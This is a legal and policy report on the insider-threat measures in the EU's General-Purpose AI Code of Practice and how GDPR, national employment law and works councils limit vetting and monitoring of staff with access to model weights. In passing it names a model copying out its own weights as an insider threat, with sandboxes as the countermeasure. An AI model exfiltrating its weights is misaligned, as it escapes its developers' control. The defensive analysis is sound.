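# Insider threat measures in the EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI and their limits in European employment and privacy law

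## What the Code asks developers to do about insiders, and which laws apply alongside it

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary rulebook for companies that build general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. The European Commission published it on 10 July 2025 to give these companies a way to comply with the AI Act, the European Union's law on artificial intelligence. One of its three chapters, on safety and security, applies only to the most capable models. That chapter, the Code for short, includes measures against theft and sabotage by insiders. Developers that sign it (signatories) commit to running background checks on people who can access an unreleased model, limiting that access, and setting up alerts for when someone copies the model's files. Data protection law, national hiring rules and elected works councils all restrict how European employers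 can apply such measures to their staff, but the Code's insider measures mention none of the three.

### Why the weights need protection from staff

A model's weights, which the Code calls parameters, are the learned numbers that make it up. Training them can take months and a very large budget, but they can be copied without either. Anyone with a copy can run the model on rented hardware without the developer's filters, usage logs or account bans, and can retrain it until it no longer refuses dangerous requests. The developer cannot recall the copy. RAND, the American research institute whose report on securing model weights the Code cites as guidance, calls them the "crown jewels" of an AI organisation's work.

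Most security measures are designed to keep outsiders from reaching a model's weights. A company gives an engineer who trains the model access through nearly all of these measures in the first week.

### One line of law and a voluntary code

The legal duty behind the Code's insider threat measures is in Article 55(1)(d) of the AI Act, reproduced in activeMind.legal's *Article 55*. It requires providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. "Systemic risk" means a risk specific to the most advanced models and serious enough to affect the Union as a whole. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (individual arithmetic calculations). The experts who led the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies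 would fall under these duties, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

Article 55 does not mention employees, vetting or monitoring. Those provisions come from the Code, which is not law. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) describes the Code as a voluntary tool that 13 independent experts developed with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders. *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI*, by the law firm Paul, Weiss, notes that it creates no legally binding obligations. Article 55(2) lets providers rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised European standard exists. However, the chapter itself, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, states that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence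 of compliance".

By 1 August 2025, 26 companies had signed the Code, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). Meta had said it would not. Companies that don't sign must still meet the Article 55 duty and show in some other way that they do. According to the European Commission, the signatories have since formed a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to apply the Code consistently. The AI Office is the part of the Commission that enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models.

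So a signatory cannot tell an applicant in Munich that EU law requires a background check. The law requires adequate security, and the check is one of the measures listed in the Code, which the company chose to sign.

### The insider provisions

The list falls under Commitment 6, in which signatories commit to keeping the risks from unauthorised release, unauthorised access and theft at an acceptable level. The commitment lasts until the developer publishes the weights for download or securely deletes them. It does not cover a model that is less capable than at least one model anyone can already download, presumably because a thief would gain little. Each release of a strong open model can therefore exempt other developers' models and remove the Code's reason for vetting the people who handle them.

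Measure 6.1 requires each signatory to define a Security Goal, which must state the threat actors, including insiders, that its defences are meant to stop. Measure 6.2 commits signatories to the security measures in Appendix 4. Signatories may phase these in as a model grows more capable, and may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same result.

The glossary defines "insider threats" broadly, covering both "hostile operations by humans, AI models, and/or AI systems" with access to the organisation's sensitive resources and accidental leakage of the model. The examples include senior management and a senior member of the research team, so seniority is not a reason to leave someone out. They also include disgruntled employees, industrial spies who have infiltrated the company, and a model that copies out its own weights.

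The glossary defines outside attackers' strength as that of roughly ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation, with no prior access to the target. It gives no comparable measure for insiders, so signatories have no benchmark for their vetting. This is a problem because the legality of a check under European privacy law depends on whether it is necessary, which is hard to judge without knowing how determined an insider the check has to stop.

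Appendix 4.4 carries the heading "Insider threats". Each of its four points pairs a result, the mitigation objective, with a measure for achieving it:

1. To protect the weights from insider threats that try to gain access through work, signatories run background checks on employees and contractors. The checks cover those who have, or might reasonably obtain, read or write access to unreleased weights or to the systems that manage such access.
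2. To make people aware of the risk, they provide training on recognising and reporting insider threats.
3. To reduce the risk that a model copies itself out, they put sandboxes around it, such as virtual machines that isolate the code it runs.
4. To reduce the risk of sabotage, they check training data for signs of tampering.

The rest of this report covers the measures aimed at people, because those are the ones that European employment and privacy law restricts. It leaves out sandboxes and tampering checks, which concern models and data.

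The first point calls for background checks, but the Code's glossary does not define the term, which could mean anything from a call to a former employer to a search of court records in several countries. The objective also focuses on people trying to get in, such as a spy applying for a job, much more than on trusted employees who turn against the company years later. Because the Code sets no interval for repeating the check, a single check at hiring would arguably satisfy the wording.

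Six further points in Appendix 4 touch staff without standing under the insider heading.

| Point | Result to achieve | Listed measure |
|---|---|---|
| 4.2(2) | No unauthorised copying of weights to unmanaged devices | Access management on all devices that store weights, with alerts on copying to unmanaged devices |
| 4.3(1) | No unnecessary access to weights through software interfaces | Authorisation of required software and persons only, multi-factor authentication, a review at least every six months |
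| 4.3(4) | Less risk from insiders and compromised accounts | A limit on the number of people with non-hardened interface access |
| 4.5(4) | Validation of the measures against insiders | Periodic personnel integrity testing |
| 4.5(6) | Detection of suspicious or malicious activity | Endpoint Detection and Response and/or intrusion detection tools on all networks and devices |
| 4.5(7) | Timely and effective response to malicious activity | A security team that monitors the alerts and handles incidents |

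Non-hardened access is access without protective limits, such as a cap on how fast data can leave. Endpoint Detection and Response (EDR) is software on each laptop or server that records activity and flags suspicious patterns. Integrity testing, which the glossary does not define, usually means staging a situation to see whether an employee follows the rules.

Points 4.3(1) and 4.3(4) of the Code together amount to much the same thing as "least privilege", the security profession's term for giving each person only the access that the job requires, for as long as the job requires it. The Code does not use that term, and it has no heading on monitoring staff. But a company that sets alerts on copying, installs EDR on every device and pays a team to read the results is monitoring its staff. It is also monitoring far more of them than it vets, because background checks cover only people near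 the weights, while detection tools "on all networks and devices" also cover staff such as accountants and receptionists.

### How the wording changed in drafting

The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) stated that a signatory's insider measures "will include" background checks and training. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which the Commission dated 11 March 2025, changed these to "illustrative examples" and added sandboxes. The test was whether the signatory met SL3, a security level from RAND's report that the draft tied to well-resourced non-state attackers. The chairs explained the change as a response to complaints that the security measures were too prescriptive.

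The final text is firmer again. The listed measures are now the default, and a signatory that departs from one has to achieve the objective by other means. The insider measure no longer refers to the SL3 benchmark or to American technical standards on insider-threat programmes and personnel screening. The glossary definition, the check for tampered training data and the integrity testing are new. The limit on how many people have non-hardened access was in the second draft, was missing from the third and came back in the final version, this time with insiders as the stated reason.

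The third draft extended background checks to people with access to "associated assets", which included algorithmic insights, training data and training code. Point 4.4(1) is narrower and covers only the weights and the systems that manage access to them. It therefore leaves out a researcher who knows how the model is trained but cannot access the weights. This helps with privacy law, since fewer people have to disclose their history. It also leaves a security gap, though background checks would not easily have closed it. RAND later reported that such insights are spread across code, documents, conversations and human expertise, and are much harder to contain than weights.

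No version of the Code's insider measures referred to employment or privacy law. The third draft's security commitment named two Union laws, the NIS2 Directive and the Cyber Resilience Act, but both concern cybersecurity, and the final security provisions name neither. The third draft's preamble included a general clause on reading the whole Code in accordance with "applicable Union laws".

### The laws that apply alongside

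In the final text, Samwald and colleagues instead write in recital (d) that the chapter "forms part of, and is complemented by, other Union laws". The recital also covers confidentiality and whistleblower protection, but not staff vetting. It refers to Union law, while most rules on hiring and works councils are national. This does not weaken those rules, because a voluntary code cannot set aside a statute. Article 2(7) of the AI Act also provides that the Act does not affect EU data protection law.

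That law is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has governed the use of information about identifiable people since May 2018. It applies to almost every measure against insiders, because a reference from a former employer, a door-badge log and an EDR alert tied to a username are all personal data. An employer needs one of the six legal bases in Article 6 before using such data. It must collect only what the purpose requires, tell people what it does with the data and delete the data once the purpose no longer requires them. If the processing is likely to put people's rights at high risk, Article 35 requires the employer to write an impact assessment first. Article 10 separately restricts the use of information on criminal convictions. Article 88 allows each member state to add more specific rules for the workplace, so the requirements differ somewhat between countries.

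Employment law varies much more between countries. National statutes and courts determine what an employer may ask an applicant, whether a false answer justifies dismissal and how much evidence must support a suspicion. The EU sets minimum standards on some matters, such as discrimination, but has no common set of rules for screening applicants. A Californian developer with teams in Paris, Munich and Dublin therefore works under three sets of rules. Choosing Californian law in the employment contracts does not help much. Under Article 8 of the Rome I Regulation, which determines which country's law governs a contract, employees keep the mandatory protections of the law that would apply without that choice. This is normally the law of the country where they habitually work.

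Works councils are the third constraint, and probably the least familiar to an American company. Employees elect a works council to represent them to management. Depending on the country and the subject, management may have to inform the council, consult it before deciding, or get its consent. The council's strongest power is co-determination, under which the employer may not introduce a measure until the council agrees or an arbitrator decides. In Germany this right covers technical systems for monitoring employees' behaviour or performance, so it is directly relevant to EDR. The two sides usually record what they agree in a works agreement, a written contract that binds them both. A German workplace has a council only if its employees have elected one.

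### Enforcement so far

Article 55 has applied since 2 August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce it until 2 August 2026. The Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Models that were already on the market when the rules began to apply have a further year, according to a notice from Malta's data protection authority (IDPC, *European Commission receives final version of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*).

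Within weeks of gaining its new powers, the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with additional questions on Article 55 for those whose models carry systemic risk, writes Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Henna Virkkunen, the Commissioner responsible for technology, said the main concern was how developers reduce the risk of humans or AI stealing the model. The requests did not go to every provider, because the Commission had already been in close contact with some. Virkkunen did not name the recipients or mention vetting or monitoring staff in the interview, so it is unclear how far the AI Office has looked into the measures on people. If a developer does not reply, the Commission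 can repeat the request and then fine the developer.

Data protection authorities can also fine developers. Under Article 83 of the GDPR, a developer that processes its employees' data without a valid legal basis risks a fine of up to 4% of worldwide annual turnover or €20 million, whichever is higher. The maximum fine a signatory faces for vetting its staff unlawfully is therefore higher than the maximum for protecting its model weights inadequately.

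## Deciding who can reach the weights and reducing their number

Vetting people unlawfully can bring a higher fine than protecting the weights badly, so a signatory has good reason to vet only the people it must. Appendix 4.4(1) of the Code, which covers background checks, sets this minimum, but almost every phrase in it leaves room for argument about who counts. The signatory can also reduce the number of people it must vet by removing access from those who don't need it.

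### Reading the clause phrase by phrase

The Code's glossary doesn't define "employees" or "contractors". If the signatory is a Californian company and an engineer in Munich works for its German subsidiary, the engineer is not, strictly speaking, the signatory's employee. That reading would defeat the measure, and under recital (i) of the chapter by Samwald and colleagues, signatories should interpret every measure in light of its purpose. "Contractor" could mean a freelancer, an agency worker or a whole company that supplies a service. Background checks mainly make sense for individuals, so the better reading covers the people a supplier sends as well as those the signatory hires itself. The newsletter *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes a reported breach in April 2026 in which an unauthorised group reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model through a third-party contractor's access. Reaching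 a model falls well short of copying its weights, but someone trying to steal weights could also go through a contractor.

The clause covers people who "have or might reasonably obtain" access to the weights. The company's permission records should show who has access, but it is much harder to decide who might reasonably obtain it. Anyone in the building might get in by stealing a colleague's password, so "reasonably" has to exclude that possibility, or the clause would cover the entire workforce. A workable test is whether the person could get access through normal procedures without anyone making a new decision about whether they should have it.

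**"Read or write access."** Someone with read access can copy the weights, and someone with write access can alter them, for example to plant a hidden flaw. The labels in a permission system can mislead, so the test for read access is whether the person could reconstruct the file. RAND points out that code that returns a single weight can be run repeatedly until it has returned them all. An engineer who can run the model with any loss function (the formula that scores its output during training) can also extract the weights.

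The glossary doesn't define **"unreleased"** either. The weights of a model that customers can only use through a website or a programming interface are still unreleased, even years after launch, because the protection under Commitment 6 ends only when the provider publishes or deletes the weights. If "unreleased" meant "not yet on the market", the duty to check people would lapse on launch day, although a stolen copy would be just as dangerous as the day before. The glossary also treats "model" as covering many versions, so a copy fine-tuned for one internal project counts.

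"Systems that manage the access" include the servers that check identities, the permissions database and the store of encryption keys. Read literally, the phrase covers an auditor who can view permissions but not change them. Viewing permissions does not let the auditor reach the weights, but anyone who can read the stored keys is close to having the weights. It seems sensible to include people who can change permissions or read keys, and to leave out those who can only view permissions.

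The list can start from the internal registry of every device and location where weights are stored, which signatories should already have under Appendix 4.2(1). For each entry, the company can ask who can log in, who can grant a login, and who would automatically receive one in an emergency. It should also ask which software can read the files and who controls that software. A researcher without access may be running an AI coding agent that has it, and can then tell the agent to copy the file. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template from an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, suggests giving AI systems no direct access to weights, which would remove this problem.

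### Six hard cases

The list of people who can reach the weights should include on-call engineers, who repair the service when it fails at night. They may have no access on an ordinary day, but they get temporary rights to the servers when an alert comes in, and nobody reconsiders then whether they should have them.

A researcher who can only query the model does not belong on the list of people with access to the weights, because an internal chat window reveals no more of the weights than a paying customer sees. If the same tool also lets the researcher run their own code against the model, they should be listed, for the reasons RAND gives.

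A data-centre technician can touch the servers but has no login. Appendix 4.2(6) of the Code covers such staff by restricting entry to "required personnel only" and adding regular inspections, but it doesn't mention background checks. If the disks are encrypted and the technician can't access the keys, a stolen disk is unreadable, so the technician effectively has no read access. A technician who also services the machines that hold the keys should be on the list of people who can reach the weights.

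If a cloud provider holds the keys to decrypt the weights, its administrators can read them and count as contractors on the wider reading of that word. The signatory isn't their employer and has no obvious right to their personal files, but it can require by contract that the provider vet them and confirm that it has done so. RAND's advice is stricter, allowing no third-party service access to the weights at its third security level, SL3.

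The glossary names senior management among possible insiders, but the background-check point depends on access, so rank alone doesn't qualify a senior executive for a check. Most chief executives have no login to a training cluster, but they often have the authority to tell an administrator to create one. An executive who can do that without a second person's approval "might reasonably obtain" access, and one who approves requests in the permission system already has write access to a system that manages access. A company can take its chief executive off the list by building an approval process that the chief executive can't override.

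The drafters evidently had external evaluators in mind. Appendix 3.5 tells signatories to give independent evaluators adequate access to the model "without prejudice to Appendix 4.4, point (1)", so the duty to provide access doesn't cancel the duty to run checks. Whether checks are needed depends on how deep the access goes. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), outside evaluators often get only "black-box" access, which lets them send inputs and read outputs, while "white-box" access includes the weights. Appendix 3.4 mentions intermediate forms, such as access to the model's internal activations and to versions with few safeguards, and METR's template lists much the same items. None of these requires handing over the weights, so most evaluators are probably outside the clause today. That could change. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*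 (2026) notes that the Code never explains what appropriate access means in practice, and argues that deeper access would make evaluations more rigorous.

Vetting evaluators also creates a conflict that the Code doesn't address. The glossary requires evaluators to be free from the signatory's control, but a signatory that runs the checks learns private facts about the people who judge its model and can reject the ones it dislikes. It would be better for the evaluator's own employer to run the checks and certify the result.

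### Least privilege as a personnel measure

The Code's own measures for reducing the number of people who can reach the weights are individual authorisations, six-monthly reviews and the limit on non-hardened access in Appendix 4.3. The Code gives no figure for that limit.

The reviews matter because people tend to accumulate access. Martin and Mercer (2025), in *I'm Sorry Dave*, which applies lessons from personnel security to AI, describe "privilege creep", in which people change roles and nobody cancels their old access rights. They add that insiders typically acquire more access than their role gives them, sometimes on purpose. A list based on job titles will therefore miss people, such as an engineer who has moved to marketing but can still log in to the training cluster. A review works best if access ends unless someone renews it, since a busy manager who receives a list of 40 names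 will probably approve them all.

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) predates the Code but remains the most detailed public advice on numbers. At its second security level, the whole relevant development team may still have access. Insiders are outside the threat model at that level, even though RAND counts them among the biggest risks to a system of this kind. SL3, which RAND designed to stop insiders as well as criminal groups, is much tighter:

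- Nobody can simply read the weights file. People work through interfaces that make copying difficult.
- At most 100 people may run their own code on the weights in an environment that limits how much data can leave.
- At most 50 may work directly with the weights on an isolated network, in a room that no storage device may enter or leave.
- At most 20 may be able to make copies, and each full copy needs approval from several people, including a senior executive such as the head of information security.
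- No one keeps access permanently. Permissions expire and need renewal.
- At least two people must approve any change to sensitive code, and there must be no way around this rule.

The cap on how many people have access and the limits on how much data each can take out depend on each other. RAND suggests that a researcher might have a quota of one gigabyte of output a month. At that rate, one person would need more than 80 years to extract a one-terabyte model. RAND advises assuming that a useful copy could be a tenth the size of the full file, which cuts the time to about eight years. Fifty people working together, or one attacker who had taken over 50 accounts, could extract that smaller copy in two months.

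RAND based the figures of 100, 50 and 20 on consultations with experts rather than data on past thefts, and only two of the 32 people it interviewed specialised in insider threats. The experts disagreed particularly about how many people should have access. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number falls to the "low tens", while others thought such a cut unnecessary, unfeasible or unjustified. The caps are therefore best treated as a rough guide to scale. A signatory with 400 people on its list should be able to explain why it needs so many, but a list of 110 should not in itself count as a failure.

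RAND also recommended background checks for all employees, with extensive screening every six months for those with access to the weights or other sensitive systems. The Code adopted neither idea, and its six-month interval applies only to permissions.

Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) extend this approach to the techniques behind the models in RAND's follow-up, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*. Their central principle is to divide knowledge into compartments so that fewer people know the whole of a method. They warn that this disrupts daily work more than protecting weights does. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes a project with over 50 participants, some from AI laboratories, to write a standard for RAND's highest security level that includes insider security.

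### Why cutting access comes before vetting

When a company removes a researcher's access to the weights, it learns only that the researcher can do the job without it. A background check can reveal a person's debts, family circumstances and past, and the employer can't unlearn what it finds. If a company vets 300 people and then discovers that only 115 needed access, it has collected personal information on the other 185 unnecessarily. Under European data protection law, the test is whether a less intrusive measure would have been enough, and for those 185 people, removing access would have been.

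Reducing the number of people with access also protects against insiders whom a check at hiring would miss. Martin and Mercer report that most known insiders turned against their organisation after joining it, and that deliberate infiltration is less common. A check at hiring reveals little about grievances that develop years later, but an employee with a grievance can't easily steal weights they have no access to. Martin and Mercer caution that access controls are never completely secure and that a determined insider can usually find a way round them. They also call the evidence on insider risk flimsy, so restricting access shouldn't replace other security measures.

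Restricting access to the weights burdens staff, mostly researchers. RAND concedes that many existing workflows, including popular software for debugging and for studying a model's inner workings, need full access to the weights. A researcher who loses it may work more slowly or have to abandon a project. That is a serious objection to cutting access too far, especially if the work that suffers is safety research. But the harm is to productivity, and a better interface can partly offset it, whereas no comparable fix makes an unnecessary criminal-record check less intrusive.

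Shortening the list first also reduces the work in the later steps, because the company has to justify checks on fewer people and monitor the activity of fewer people with access to the weights.

### A worked example: from 300 people to 115

Take an invented developer that has never limited access to its weights. Its registry and permission records show 300 people in scope.

| Group | Before | After |
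|---|---|---|
| Researchers with direct read access | 220 | 35 |
| On-call engineers | 60 | 60 |
| Access administrators | 12 | 12 |
| Contractors | 8 | 8 |
| Total | 300 | 115 |

The company asks each research team what it does with the weights. Most of the 220 researchers run tests on the model and read the results, which they can do through a restricted interface that never returns the weights. The company moves 185 of them to that interface. The other 35 study the model's internals and keep direct access. This cuts the list of people with direct access by more than 60% without the company asking anyone a personal question.

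Whether the 185 are still in scope depends on how easily they can regain direct access. If the system approves anyone who used to have it, and does so within hours of a request, all 185 still "might reasonably obtain" access, and removing them from the list has not reduced the company's risk. If regaining access requires a stated need, approval by two people and a completed background check, each of the 185 is out of scope until they apply. The company then vets perhaps a handful of them each year, each for a specific reason.

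The figure of 115 also depends on the design of the interface, because it assumes that the 185 can only run the model and not alter it. If researchers can use the interface to fine-tune the model, they can change the weights, so they stay on the list under a literal reading of "write access". RAND's proposed interface for fine-tuning doesn't let researchers read the weights, but RAND reserves it for "trusted researchers", which suggests that some vetting should remain.

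The 60 on-call engineers are now the largest group, and time-limited access doesn't take them off the list. If four are on duty at any moment, only those four can reach the weights, which greatly reduces the chance of theft. But all 60 will take a turn, so all 60 "might reasonably obtain" access and need a check. Approval by two people also makes misuse harder without shortening the list. To shorten it, the company would have to use a smaller rota or give the engineers tools that restart a failed service without exposing the weights.

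### Which law covers whom

The Code's measures apply worldwide. Appendix 4.2 concerns copies "across all devices and locations", and the background-check point has no geographical limit, so a signatory's list of people with access to the weights should include an engineer in San Francisco as well as one in Munich. European privacy and employment law cover only some of these people.

Under Article 3 of the GDPR, the regulation applies when an employer handles personal data in the context of the activities of an establishment in the EU, wherever the data itself ends up. It also applies to organisations without an EU establishment when they monitor the behaviour of people who are in the Union. Citizenship is irrelevant. Employment protections usually follow the place of work. For four engineers with identical access to the same weights, the result is roughly this:

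| Engineer | GDPR | Employment protections |
|---|---|---|
| In Munich, employed by a US developer's German subsidiary | Applies, even if the parent runs the check from California | German |
| In San Francisco, employed by the US parent | Normally does not apply | Californian and US federal |
| In San Francisco, employed directly by a French developer | Applies to checks that the French office runs | Normally Californian and US federal |
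| Working from home in Lisbon for a US developer with no EU establishment | Applies to monitoring; less clear for a single check before hiring | Portuguese |

Under Article 8 of Rome I, a temporary transfer does not change the country where an employee habitually works, so an engineer from Munich who spends three months in San Francisco keeps the German protections.

Colleagues on the same team may therefore go through different checks before receiving the same access. A thief who knows this will look for the office with the lightest vetting. Some of the company's American checks may be unlawful in Europe, so it can't apply them everywhere. It could apply the European standard everywhere, but it would then know less about its American staff than American law allows. Or it could allow no direct access to the weights from its European offices, which would simplify the vetting but leave its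 researchers there with only the restricted interface.

Governments outside Europe can impose their own rules on the same staff. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Secretary directed Anthropic to suspend access to two of its models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own employees. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence research institute RUSI, reports that Anthropic suspended access for all customers to avoid the difficulties of complying. Such an order would shut out French engineers in both Paris and San Francisco, however thoroughly the company had vetted them.

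## Finding a legal basis for vetting under the GDPR

An employer needs one of the six legal bases in Article 6 before it looks up anything about a person whom the GDPR protects. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), whose interpretation of EU law binds national courts, treats that list as exhaustive. Two of the bases, protecting someone's life and carrying out a public task laid down by law, rarely help a private employer, which leaves consent, contract, legal obligation and legitimate interests. For most vetting, only legitimate interests works, and it is not enough on its own for criminal records.

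### Consent and contract

Consent is the weakest legal basis for vetting. It counts only if the person gives it freely, and recital 43 of the GDPR says it should not serve as a basis where there is a clear imbalance between that person and the organisation processing their data. Applicants expect to lose the job if they refuse a background check, so a signed form is little evidence that they consented freely. In *Hauptpersonalrat der Lehrerinnen und Lehrer beim Hessischen Kultusministerium* (2023), a case about livestreamed school lessons in the German state of Hesse, the CJEU explained that the GDPR has a special provision for employee data because employees are subordinate to their employer.

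An engineer could also withdraw consent the day after starting work, and the employer would then have to stop using the vetting results. Consent works only where people can refuse without disadvantage, for example if applicants can prove a previous job either with old payslips or by letting the company call the former employer.

The contract basis covers data an employer needs to perform the employment contract, such as bank details for paying wages, and steps the applicant requests before signing, such as reading their CV. Vetting fits neither description, because the engineer can do the work and the company can pay for it without anyone investigating the engineer's past. A contract clause accepting vetting doesn't change this, since the CJEU held in a 2023 case involving Meta that the processing must be objectively indispensable to the contract. Checking a degree that the job requires probably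 passes that test.

### Legitimate interests, tested on one engineer

Article 6(1)(f) lets a company use personal data if it meets three conditions, as set out in the consultation version of the European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 1/2024*. The company must have a legitimate interest, the processing must be necessary for that interest, and the person's own interests or rights must not outweigh it. The company should record its reasoning before processing begins, because it bears the burden of proof. The Board, which brings together Europe's data protection authorities, warns against treating this basis as the default but also rejects treating it as only a last resort.

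Suppose someone in Munich applies for one of the 35 research positions that keep direct read access in the earlier example. The developer wants to confirm the applicant's identity, call their last two employers, and pay a contractor to read ten years of their social media posts.

The Board accepts only interests that are lawful, precisely articulated and present. "Stopping someone we hire from copying the weights of our unreleased model" meets that standard. "Security" is too vague, and a model that the company might train in three years' time is not a present concern. The Code is good evidence that the interest is real, since it lists background checks for the people who could copy the weights, but it cannot supply a legal basis.

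The check fails the necessity test if the developer could reasonably protect the weights just as effectively by less intrusive means. A restricted interface won't work for this post because the research requires direct access. Requiring two people to approve every copy would make theft harder, but it would not reveal that the applicant is using a false name or has invented a job. Confirming identity and recent employment therefore looks necessary. It is much less clear what the social media search would reveal about the risk of theft. If the developer is worried about an undisclosed employer, it can start with the CV and the two phone calls.

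The employer also needs to show that it considered the alternatives. In the CJEU's *Latvijas Republikas Saeima* (2021), Latvia defended a law that let anyone obtain a driver's penalty points by giving the driver's national identification number, arguing that this improved road safety. The Court was not persuaded that disclosure was necessary, partly because nothing in the file showed that the legislature had examined milder measures, such as training courses or driving bans. An employer with no record of having considered anything but a full background check would have similar difficulty showing that the check was necessary.

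Most applicants for a sensitive post expect a company to confirm who they are and where they have worked. These facts are not especially intimate, but a mistake may cost someone the job. Safeguards can tip the balance between the company's interests and the applicant's in favour of vetting. A security officer outside the hiring team could see the details and tell the manager only whether the applicant passed. The applicant could see and answer any adverse finding before the company decides. The company could also wait until it has made an offer before calling the current employer, who may not know that the applicant is looking for another job.

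So the developer can confirm the applicant's identity and contact their previous employers, but it should drop the social media search. The applicant can still object under Article 21 on grounds relating to their particular situation, such as harassment by a former manager. The developer must then stop unless it has compelling grounds that override the objection. Here, it could contact someone else instead.

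### Why the Code cannot authorise a criminal-record check

Passing the legitimate-interests test doesn't entitle an employer to look at criminal records, because Article 10 adds a condition of its own. The argument runs as follows:

1. A private employer may use criminal-offence data only where Union or national law authorises it and provides appropriate safeguards for the people concerned.
2. The Code is not law, and companies choose whether to sign it.
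3. Article 55(1)(d) of the AI Act is law, but it requires only an adequate level of cybersecurity protection and names no checks on anyone.
4. Neither of them therefore authorises a criminal-record check, and the employer needs a national law that does.

The first premise slightly simplifies Article 10, which also permits processing "under the control of official authority". An employer might argue that a certificate from a state registry meets that description. The Latvian judgment rules this out, because the CJEU reasoned that once people have obtained the data from a public body, what they do with it is no longer under official control. The employer therefore needs a law that authorises it to keep the certificate in its personnel files. This applies even if the applicant hands over the certificate willingly, because Article 10 contains no exception for consent.

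The judges were strict because information about offences concerns conduct that society disapproves of, so giving others access to it can stigmatise a person and seriously interfere with their private or professional life. They also read "offences" broadly. The term covers only criminal offences, but whether an offence is criminal depends on its nature and the severity of the possible penalty, as well as on how national law classifies it. Latvia classed its traffic offences as administrative, but the Court still held that penalty points fell under Article 10. An employer that asks about driving penalties instead of convictions may therefore face the same restriction.

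Asking informally does not help either. In the CJEU's *Endemol Shine Finland Oy* (2024), a company had orally asked a Finnish district court whether a participant in a competition it was organising had been the subject of criminal proceedings. The company argued that a spoken answer would not count as processing personal data. The Court disagreed, at least where the information comes from a filing system, such as a court's register of persons. It added that a court may not rely on public access to documents to give such data to anyone who asks without a specific interest, whether a company or a private individual.

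Some employers may prefer to buy criminal record information. Lexbase, a Swedish database, lets anyone who pays search for people involved in criminal proceedings. One man's conviction from January 2011 stayed in it until February 2024, and he sued for about €26,000. Under Swedish law, the database's constitutional protection kept the GDPR from applying. In July 2026, the CJEU ruled in *ND v Legal Newsdesk Sweden AB* that selling access to convictions is not journalism unless the seller edits the material, or at least follows an editorial policy, verifies the facts and observes the profession's ethical rules. It left the Swedish court to check the facts, but saw no sign that Lexbase did any of this. The case concerned the seller, but an employer that buys a record to decide whom to hire has an even weaker claim to be doing journalism, and needs its own authorisation under Article 10.

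None of these judgments bans record checks. In both the Latvian and the Finnish case, the Court accepted that a state may authorise or even require disclosure if the law provides safeguards. Both cases concerned disclosure to the public, so they don't determine how far a state may go in disclosing records to an employer with a specific security reason. That depends on national law, which varies by country.

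### Does the AI Act create a legal obligation to vet?

A signatory's lawyers could dispute the third premise. Article 55(1)(d) of the AI Act imposes a binding duty, which may be general. Recital 45 of the GDPR allows a single law to be the basis for several kinds of processing, and recital 41 does not require an act of parliament. Under Article 6(3) of the GDPR, the law "may" specify details such as the types of data and the storage periods, which implies that it need not. On this view, the AI Act creates the obligation and the Code, which was drawn up under a procedure in the Act and endorsed by the Commission, spells it out. A signatory that skipped background checks would have to justify itself to a regulator that can impose fines, so in practice the checks are hardly optional.

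This is a serious argument, but it relies on only part of recital 41. The recital also requires a legal basis to be clear and precise, and its application to be foreseeable to the people subject to it. An engineer could foresee passwords and locked doors from the words "adequate level of cybersecurity protection", but could hardly foresee a search of court records. The Code doesn't define "background checks" or specify which offences matter, how far back the employer may look, who sees the result or when the employer deletes it. In the Latvian case, the CJEU required legislation that interferes with privacy to contain "clear and precise rules" on its scope and application.

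Companies can also decline to sign the Code, and those that sign can replace a listed measure. Samwald and colleagues give a company's "organisational context and digital infrastructure" as one possible reason to do so. Meta had said it would not sign, and it faces the same Article 55 duty as the companies that did. If Article 55 binds two providers but only one of them has to run a check, the duty to run it can't come from that article.

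For ordinary data, such as a work history, the objection still has some force, because Article 6(1)(c) does not require safeguards in the way that Article 10 does. A court might accept that adequate security implies knowing who your administrators are. That ruling would help the employer little, since the legitimate interests basis already covers such checks, but the engineer would lose the right to object under Article 21, which does not apply to processing based on a legal obligation.

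The objection fails for criminal-offence data. Article 10 of the GDPR requires the authorising law to provide safeguards, and neither Article 55 of the AI Act nor the Code's insider measures contain any for the people whom a company checks. The Commission can approve a code under Article 56(6) of the AI Act through an implementing act, a binding measure that would give it "general validity within the Union". This would undermine the second premise, but the Code would still need rules to protect the people being vetted. The Commission's endorsement in August 2025 was an assessment that the Code is adequate, not an implementing act.

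### Sensitive information that vetting turns up

Article 9 covers a different set of data: ethnic origin, political opinions, religion, trade union membership, health, sex life, sexual orientation, genetic data, and biometric data used to identify someone. It prohibits using this data unless one of its own exceptions applies, and legitimate interests is not one of them. Explicit consent is an exception, but the imbalance of power discussed earlier is a problem here too. Other exceptions depend on employment law or on a law that serves a substantial public interest, and the Code is neither, as explained above.

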